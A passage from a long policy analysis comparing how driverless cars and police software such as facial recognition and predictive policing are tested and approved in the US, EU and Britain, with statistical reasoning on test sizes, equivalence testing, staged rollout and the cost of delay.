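If a maker had developed a safety case for a driverless car, states could not ban the car's sale. They would keep their powers over traffic law, vehicle registration, inspections and insurance. The bill does not list operating permits like California's among the powers states would lose or keep, so courts might have to decide whether those permits survive. If they did not, the only official body that now examines evidence before a driverless taxi service opens in California could no longer block one, even if no official had seen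 the maker's safety case.

The bill's reporting rules are better, though incomplete. Every quarter, makers would report how many miles their systems drive, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. But makers would have to report only total miles and miles in commercial service, and the requirement would end after five years. Crash rates differ so much between cities that a national total would not allow a fair comparison with human drivers. The bill's definition of a reportable crash also leaves out incidents in which nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

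A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others supported it and unions opposed it. By June the full committee had passed part of its transport package without any major provision on driverless vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), although a separate bill covered driverless trucks.

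### Type approval in Europe and Britain

In the EU, the maker of a fully automated vehicle applies to a national approval authority. Under a 2022 regulation, the authority or a test body it appoints must examine the maker's documents, audit how the company manages safety, and test the vehicle on a track and on the road. If the vehicle fails, the maker cannot sell it. The regulation originally limited sales to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, which limited the harm a mistaken approval could cause.

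The 2022 regulation suggests an acceptance criterion of one death per ten million hours of driving, but lets the maker justify a different measure. At an average of 30 mph, the suggested rate equals one death per 300 million miles. Waymo's whole fleet had driven about 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, so nobody could demonstrate that rate with a few prototypes before sale. The authority has to judge the maker's simulations and reasoning, and can check only a sample of them on the track.

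In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Makers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, and monitor and report how the cars perform after sale. Each car must also record safety data that officials can examine.

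The two sets of UN rules differ in who gives approval. UN Regulation No. 185 contains uniform provisions for approving vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and participating countries recognise one another's approvals. A country that adopts the global technical regulation (GTR) for automated driving systems (ADS) can apply it through type approval or self-certification, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The United States takes part only in the treaty behind the GTR, so it could adopt the technical requirements and still let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

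Neither set of rules works much like an exam. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach is sensible because the software can meet an endless variety of situations, and makers would tune their cars to any fixed course. It also means that two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations and governs motor sport, called the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

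Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. A named company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

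The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a longer prison term if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. A company's own safety case is easier to trust when a manager can go to prison for lying in it. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. A pilot that works like a taxi service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority as well as a national permit.

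### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some police uses and requires a conformity assessment for others. The bans have applied since February 2025. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview did. Police may not use software to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. A list like Chicago's might escape that ban, because it drew on arrest records and police staff reviewed the scores.

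The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it in advance, except in emergencies. A force in the EU could not put a wanted shoplifter on a watchlist, as a British force can. These limits protect passers-by by making scans rarer, but they do not test whether the cameras work.

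The EU's AI Act requires developers to test "high-risk" systems before sale, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, and to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. High-risk systems include facial recognition for identifying people and several other police tools. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on differences between groups, so each developer chooses its own thresholds.

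The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rules on who checks the developer's work, as worded before the 2026 amendments. For facial recognition, this depends on technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that has followed the standards in full can choose internal control, which means checking its own documents and declaring that the system complies. If the standards do not exist, or the developer has followed only part of them, an outside body must assess the system.

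A public regulator, usually the national data protection authority, must assess a system meant for police, while developers selling to other customers can pick any approved assessor. This makes police assessments more independent than those under the car rules in one respect, because the company cannot choose a lenient assessor. The regulator can see the training and test data, and must run its own tests if it finds the developer's inadequate. However, data protection authorities employ mainly lawyers, and few have ever tested an algorithm.

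This outside check may turn out to be rare, because it is compulsory only while standards are missing or when a developer departs from them. Once standards on accuracy and bias are ready, a supplier that follows them can certify its own police facial recognition. Following a standard for how to test also doesn't guarantee a good result.

Article 43 requires only internal control for other high-risk police systems, such as software that estimates a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, and tools that assess the reliability of evidence. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems later. Software like PredPol's is probably exempt even from internal control, because the Act's list covers police tools that assess people and does not mention forecasts about places. A forecast that sends officers to the same housing complex thousands of times still affects the people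 who live there.

None of these testing duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market by then is covered only if its developer substantially changes it, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that buys facial recognition in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before anybody has to assess it.

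A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Changes that a learning system makes after sale do not count as substantial if the developer described them in advance. This reasonably avoids repeating the paperwork for every update, but it relies on the developer to decide correctly which updates matter.

### Britain's police and the plan of November 2026

As interpreted in the Bridges judgment, the equality duty requires British police to enquire about bias but does not prescribe a test. National police guidance also requires an officer of at least superintendent rank, or an inspector in an emergency, to authorise each deployment of live facial recognition in writing, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). The authorising officer therefore belongs to the force that wants to use the cameras.

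The Home Office also requires independent bias testing of any facial recognition algorithm it pays for. This is the closest thing Britain has to a compulsory test, but a police force can avoid it by buying software with its own money.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would replace this patchwork with a single law. A new watchdog would set standards with the government and monitor whether police forces meet them, and a statutory code of practice would contain the detailed rules. The Home Office said it would make clear that police technology must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender or race. In its consultation a year earlier, the government had said only that it "could" require testing.

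The government has promised compulsory testing but has not yet specified it. In its announcement, it did not name a tester, say who would choose one, set a pass mark, or say whether a force would have to wait for the result before using a system. It mentioned testing for bias, but not for how many wanted people a system finds. Software that missed half the wanted people in every ethnic group would treat the groups equally, but its usefulness would be doubtful.

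The Home Office's announcement shows why the pass mark matters. The department said tests had "proven" its new algorithm for retrospective searches to be without bias, but the laboratory had found only that differences between groups were not statistically significant at some settings, which is a weaker result.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, broadly welcomed the plan. But in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster listed what it leaves open:

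- what Parliament will put in the law itself, and what it will leave to the code of practice
- how police will measure whether a use is necessary and proportionate
- who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable
- what meaningful oversight will look like in practice
- how national technical and operational standards will come about
- how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses
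- whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise

The most important question for testing is who decides whether a technology works. The new law will change little if each police force decides, but if the watchdog does, Britain will for the first time have a body outside the police that could judge a system before rollout.

As described, the watchdog's power to stop a system is weak. A police force could start using the software without permission. To stop it, the watchdog would have to persuade a court to grant an injunction, which it could seek in extreme cases where the force breaks the rules. A maker of driverless cars, by contrast, will have to persuade the transport secretary before it can start.

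EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government plans to include the changes in its Police Reform Bill, and that the commissioner expects more detail when the bill reaches Parliament. Meanwhile, the government is tripling the number of facial recognition vans available to forces. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry on 25 November into whether such technologies deliver the benefits that police expect.

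### American rules for police software

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The tests must reflect how the system will work in practice. Many law enforcement uses count as high-impact. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. If a supplier will not share its code or data, the agency can test the system by querying it and examining the output.

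However, the agency that wants the system runs or arranges this test, and its own chief AI officer can waive the requirement. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, while most American police officers work for cities and counties.

Virginia has the clearest testing rule for facial recognition used by local police. Under a law that took effect in July 2022, the state's purchasing office cannot approve the software unless NIST has evaluated it. The algorithm must have scored at least 98% "true positives" on a relevant set of NIST's images, with only minimal differences between demographic groups. This gives police an independent, published result before they use the software.

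The law's weakness is its pass mark, which sets no maximum false positive rate, so a developer could reach 98% by lowering the threshold. The biased algorithm in Britain's national police database found the right person often enough to pass. The requirement of minimal differences might have stopped it, but the law does not define "minimal" or specify whether the requirement applies to missed matches or false ones.

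A Washington State law passed in 2020 requires agencies to test facial recognition in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. This testing includes the cameras and staff, which Virginia's rule does not cover. The supplier must also provide a way for outsiders to run independent tests of accuracy and of differences between groups. If such a test finds a serious unfair difference and the supplier can confirm it, the supplier has 90 days to produce a plan to reduce it.

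Washington's right of access would have greatly helped the outsiders testing Corsight's software in Essex. But Washington sets no pass mark, and the agency judges its own operational test. A rule that combined Washington's access and operational test with a better version of Virginia's fixed score would be stronger than either state's current rule.

Some cities have banned some of these technologies rather than rely on testing. San Francisco barred its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition in 2019, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. But a ban prevents police from using a system that might work well.

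### The regimes compared

The table shows the position in December 2026, including laws that have passed but do not yet apply.

| Regime | Who tests | When | What outsiders can examine | What the public sees | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules, driverless cars | Maker | No driving test required before sale | Records that NHTSA demands | Crash reports, partly redacted | NHTSA, by recall |
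| California, driverless cars | Maker | Before each permit | What the maker submits | Permits and crash reports | State, by refusing or suspending a permit |
| EU type approval, driverless cars | Maker, then authority or its test body | Before sale | Vehicle, documents, safety management | Little of the evidence | Approval authority |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act (full effect due in 2027) | Maker, with government approval | Before use | Information the government requires | Yearly government report on safety | Transport secretary |
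| EU AI Act, police facial recognition (from December 2027) | Developer; a regulator if standards are missing or not followed | Before sale; older police systems by August 2030 | Documents and data, sometimes the model | Little, as police entries go in a closed register | Regulator |
| EU AI Act, police tools that assess people (from December 2027) | Developer | As above | What the regulator demands | As above | Regulator |
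| Britain, police facial recognition | Whoever the force or Home Office chooses | No fixed time | What the supplier agrees to | What the force or Home Office publishes | The force, the data protection regulator or a court |
| US federal agencies | The agency | Before use | What the contract allows | List of systems, summary of waivers | The agency |
| Virginia, police facial recognition | NIST | Before approval to buy | Compiled software | NIST's results | State purchasing office |
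| Washington State, facial recognition | The agency; outsiders may also test | Before serious decisions | A testing interface | The agency's report on its planned use | The agency or a court |

### Is a headlamp more strictly tested than police software?

In the EU, type approval covers new vehicles and their systems, components and separate technical units (European Commission, 2025). A headlamp maker, for example, must send the headlamp to an outside test body and get an authority's approval before selling it. The EU will require less outside testing of software whose results may contribute to an arrest. Developers of software that estimates whether someone will commit a crime will only have to check their own work, and not before December 2027. Police facial recognition will sometimes need an outside assessment, but developers that follow the standards can avoid one.

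Britain requires type approval for many car parts but has no compulsory outside test for police software that a force buys with its own money. This contrast doesn't hold in the United States, where headlamp makers certify their own products. In Virginia, police facial recognition needs a score from an independent test, which headlamps don't need.

There is a good reason for part of the difference. A laboratory can measure a headlamp's beam against a numerical standard that engineers agreed on long ago, and the lamp will shine much the same on any road. A facial recognition system's error rate depends on the watchlist, the camera and the crowd, so approving the software alone would give less assurance about how it will perform in use. That is a reason to test the whole system where police will use it, as Washington State requires, but it doesn't explain why the developer should judge the results.

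Type approval does not guarantee an honest result either. Volkswagen's diesel cars had European approval when American researchers discovered how much they emitted on the road. European carmakers could choose which country's authority to apply to, and they paid the test bodies themselves, much as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors. The EU has since tightened supervision of the authorities and test bodies, and has given the Commission power to check cars already on sale and fine makers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. No regulator has a comparable programme to buy or borrow police software already in use and retest it.

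## How much testing is enough, and what does waiting cost?

A regulator that requires a test must also decide how large it should be. A few thousand trials can show how often a system makes a common error. But road deaths are so rare that no practical amount of test driving before rollout can show whether a self-driving car kills fewer people than human drivers do, and part of that evidence has to come from public use.

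### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a test with no failures, the tester can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean result unlikely, by convention less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

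Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, according to a guideline statisticians call the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The table gives their results for deaths and for more frequent events.

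| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are 20% safer, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum, and they are enough only if no one dies. A test that allows one death requires about 435 million miles, and the developer has to choose between the two tests before starting. *ISO 21448*, an international standard for automated driving, uses the same formula to decide when a test can stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that a developer may not extend the test after a failure. If extensions were allowed, a car exactly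 as deadly as human drivers could pass with either no deaths in 275 million miles or one death in 435 million, which would raise its chance of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

Even a car with half the death rate of human drivers would have a 78% chance of killing somebody within 275 million miles and failing the test.

For facial recognition, British police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. To show that a system meets this, about 3,000 people would have to pass without a false alert. On one day of the National Physical Laboratory's filming on Oxford Street, about 38,000 people passed in eight hours, so 3,000 would have taken about 40 minutes. But the calculation assumes independent trials, and someone who resembles a face on the watchlist will probably set off the system again, as one of the laboratory's volunteers did. The number of different people therefore matters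 more than the number of passes.

A tester would need about 18,000 people to show that each of six demographic groups meets the limit. The laboratory's very long watchlist would reduce that number, because a limit of one in 1,000 with a watchlist of 18,000 images corresponds to one in 100 with 180,000. The tester would then need only about 300 people per group, but the laboratory's largest group had 86.

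### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

The laboratory judged Corsight's software equitable at threshold 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. It had recognised 94% of appearances by 51 Black men and 86% of appearances by 86 white men. If each man counts as one trial, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.94 × 0.06/51 + 0.86 × 0.14/86) ≈ 0.05.

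The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the 8-point gap, from roughly −2 to +18 points. It includes zero, so by this calculation the gap is not significant. But it also includes 15 points, which would matter a great deal to the police and to the men concerned. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point gap, a tester would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.86 × 0.14)/0.08² ≈ 217

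men in each group.

This approximation is pessimistic because it treats each man as a single hit or miss, although each walked past about ten times. The laboratory published how much the men's individual detection rates varied. Using those figures narrows the interval to about +3 to +13 points and reduces the number needed to about 60 per group. The narrower interval excludes zero, but it compares the two most extreme of the six groups.

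Based on the same figures, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points between Black and white men, or 10 points between Black and white women. With a correction for comparing every pair of groups, the gaps would have to be about 10 and 13 points for the same chance of detection. The test could easily have missed smaller differences.

The false alerts at threshold 55 are even less conclusive. One of the 60 Black women (1.7%) set off false alerts, and none of the 168 white volunteers did. By the rule of three, the true share among white people could be as high as 1.8%, so the result is compatible with both equal treatment and a large bias against Black women.

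A significance test therefore favours a supplier whose product has had little testing. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the supplier. The regulator decides how large a difference it would tolerate, say 5 percentage points, and the software passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually at the 90% level, lies between −5 and +5. Corsight's result for Black and white men would fail with that limit.

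If the software treated two groups equally, the test would need about 165 to 275 people in each group to give it an 80% chance of passing, depending on how much individual detection rates vary. Six groups would take roughly 1,000 to 1,650 volunteers, compared with the laboratory's 401. The 5-point margin depends on how much unfairness the regulator will accept and can't be derived from statistics.

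Kalra and Paddock suggest a related test that would show only that self-driving cars are not much worse than human drivers. If the regulator would tolerate a death rate up to 20% higher than that of human drivers, and the cars were actually 20% safer, the distance required would fall from the 11 billion miles in the table to about 2.8 billion, which is still far too many to drive before rollout.

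### Getting more evidence from fewer miles

Simulation can reduce the test distance needed by making dangerous moments more common, as in the University of Michigan method described earlier. If a simulator stages a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as often as real drivers attempt it, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a test of particular skills, similar to a driving test. An outside tester can run both parts without seeing the car's software.

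*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tried the method on Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. The system passed on 6 of the 14 skills tested. It avoided every pedestrian on a marked crossing but had a collision in 79% of tests where someone crossed elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg was doing when Uber's car killed her. Its estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

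The result shows that rejecting a bad system takes much less evidence than approving a good one. At that crash rate, about 1,000 miles of ordinary driving would give a 95% chance of at least one crash. A regulator can therefore screen out poor products with cheap tests before anyone pays for expensive ones.

Approval depends much more on how realistic the simulator is. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real local rate of 3.00, with a similar mix of crash types. That is encouraging, but it does not prove that they would react realistically to a self-driving car that behaves unlike any human driver.

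### Setting the pass mark first

An acceptance criterion is a pass mark fixed before the test, with a stated consequence for missing it. The tester should also fix the sample size, the outcome and the end date in advance, because anyone who chooses these after seeing the data can usually get a favourable result. Waymo says it publishes its human benchmarks in advance and makes a comparison only once it has calculated that it has enough miles to detect a difference. This is good practice, although nobody outside the company enforces it.

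A single average is a poor test of whether driverless cars are safe enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), Koopman imagines driverless cars cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child on a school crossing. Hardly anyone would accept that result, despite the much better average. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of these cars for about 30 years, wants separate requirements for average harm, risk to vulnerable groups, obedience to traffic rules and several other matters, so that a car cannot make up for failing one by doing better on another.

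By the same reasoning, police facial recognition would have separate pass marks for missed suspects, false alerts and the worst-affected group. But a good product would then have more chances to fail by bad luck. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 26% chance of passing them all. A regulator that sets more pass marks must therefore require larger tests.

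### Rolling out in stages

Nobody can measure a death rate beforehand, but a regulator can limit the harm from a mistaken approval. Suppose it first lets a company drive only 5 million miles in one city. At average American rates, human drivers would have about four reported injuries over that distance and a 5% chance of a death. Cars ten times as dangerous would average about 39 injuries and half a death. The injuries would probably expose the problem before anybody died, if injuries and deaths rise together.

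Waymo's results in Atlanta show why early stages should rely on frequent events. By June 2026 its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a crash causing serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Human drivers would also have had about 24 crashes that set off an airbag, while Waymo's cars had two, a difference very unlikely to be luck.

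A limit only on the number of vehicles can be looser than it appears. The US road safety agency has approved up to 2,500 robotaxis for the company Zoox, according to the consultant Goswami. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 91 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers have about one fatality. A limit protects people better if the company has to show results before expanding, and if its permission expires when it fails to show them. Kalra and Paddock recommend this kind of regulation, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and requirements that change as evidence arrives.

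Koopman points out that any change to the software, the vehicle or the area it serves can make old results a worse guide to future safety. Waymo mostly combines miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few for each version. If a regulator restarted the mileage count after every update, no company would ever finish, but if it never restarted the count, a company could rely on miles driven by software its fleet no longer uses.

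A live trial exposes the public as soon as the system can act on people who have not agreed to take part. Police could instead run cameras with a watchlist of volunteers who stay away. Every alert would then be false, so police could count false alerts without stopping anyone, but the cameras would still scan everyone who passed. Even the National Physical Laboratory's filming captured an estimated 132,000 passers-by. Self-driving software can be tested in the background while a person drives, and crime forecasts can be tested while sealed, as they were in Kent.

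Calling a deployment a trial does not reduce the risk once officers make stops or the safety driver leaves the car. The chance of learning something can justify that risk, but only if the trial has a question, an end date and enough data to answer the question. The patrol trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia were too small to detect a realistic effect, so residents of the forecast areas got extra police attention without anybody learning whether the forecasts worked.

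### What delay costs on the roads

Waiting for better evidence can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared letting driverless cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In all 500 futures they modelled, early introduction saved more lives in the long term, and in most it also saved more in the short term.

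RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and spread faster, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

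The gap depends on assumptions about how fast cars improve and how fast people adopt them. In the model, cars can improve sooner if they are on the road sooner, which is plausible for software that learns from driving. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions and does not predict the pace of either change. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and said neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the work.

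A larger problem is that the model assumes the 10% improvement is known. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths, with the same confidence and power as in the table, would take about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. A regulator that tried to follow the policy could not tell a car that was 10% safer from one that was 10% more dangerous. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after an early crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably when they were between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

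The study is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it compares early sale with a delay of 20 years, not with a year of testing. The number of lives lost to a shorter delay depends on what the delay holds up. If a year of testing delayed every later stage of adoption by a year, the eventual loss would be the number of lives the cars save in a year at full adoption. With 39,345 American road deaths in 2024, cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would save about 28,000 lives a year. Most of that loss would be avoided if testing ran alongside a limited service while the company kept improving its cars and building more.

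*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, offers airbags as a precedent. Airbags caused an estimated 320 American deaths up to 2009, while frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,000 lives up to 2017. Early airbags were worth having despite their faults, and engineers used evidence from crashes to improve them. But airbags mainly endangered people inside the cars that had them, whereas a driverless car can kill a pedestrian who gets no benefit from the service.

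### Does the argument apply to policing?

Self-driving cars prevent some crashes and cause others, so a regulator can subtract one number from the other. Facial recognition may lead to the arrest of a violent offender, but it also scans thousands of other people and occasionally leads officers to stop the wrong person. There is no common unit for deciding how many scans or wrong stops an arrest is worth.

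Delay can still do harm. Essex Police made 120 arrests in 76 deployments, so each postponed deployment might have meant one or two fewer arrests that day. Some of the people not arrested might have gone on to hurt someone, while officers might have found others by ordinary means. A force could estimate the difference by choosing deployment days at random and comparing how many people on its watchlist it arrested in the month after days with and without the cameras.

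RAND's assumption that early use brings faster improvement is also weaker for police systems, because their mistakes leave much poorer evidence than crashes do. The predictive policing trials found no clear benefit over ordinary police maps, so there is little evidence that waiting for a better test would do any harm.

### What an independent test costs

Few prices for independent tests are public, and the National Physical Laboratory's report on Corsight doesn't include one. Among the tests described earlier, the ACLU's searches cost $12.33 and the London rail police's own trial cost £320,000.

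Recruiting volunteers is probably one of the larger expenses. If each cost £200 for a day (an invented but plausible figure), the 1,000 to 1,650 people needed for the equivalence test would cost £200,000 to £330,000, about as much as the rail trial. That would be a lot for one police force but not for a national programme, especially since testers can reuse the video for every supplier's software.

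Testing need not take long either. The laboratory collected its 34.5 hours of video in five days, but the first results were published more than a year after it was hired. The test of the Police National Database took about two years, partly because publication was delayed. Publishing results faster would shorten the wait without reducing the amount of testing.

### Can a good test result justify the wrong use?

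Opponents of a technology may object to testing it at all. Somebody who thinks police should never scan crowds gains nothing from a test showing that the scans are accurate. A good result may even make things worse, because officials can present it as the answer to every objection, including those the test did not examine, such as privacy or the right to protest. More accurate software would also make it easier to track people, and a police force that has paid for a test has one more reason to go ahead with the technology.

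The objection is a good reason to decide whether a use is acceptable before testing it. The EU's AI Act partly does this by banning some police uses, however accurate the software is, and requiring testing for others. Koopman's separate requirements lead to the same conclusion, because an unlawful or unacceptable use would fail regardless of its accuracy.

The risk that testing makes a system look legitimate is a weaker reason to oppose testing where police already use the system or are about to. Without an outside test, the public has only the claims of the supplier and the police, which can also make the system look legitimate. Tests can also help opponents. For example, the Cambridge study led Essex Police to stop using its cameras for several months.
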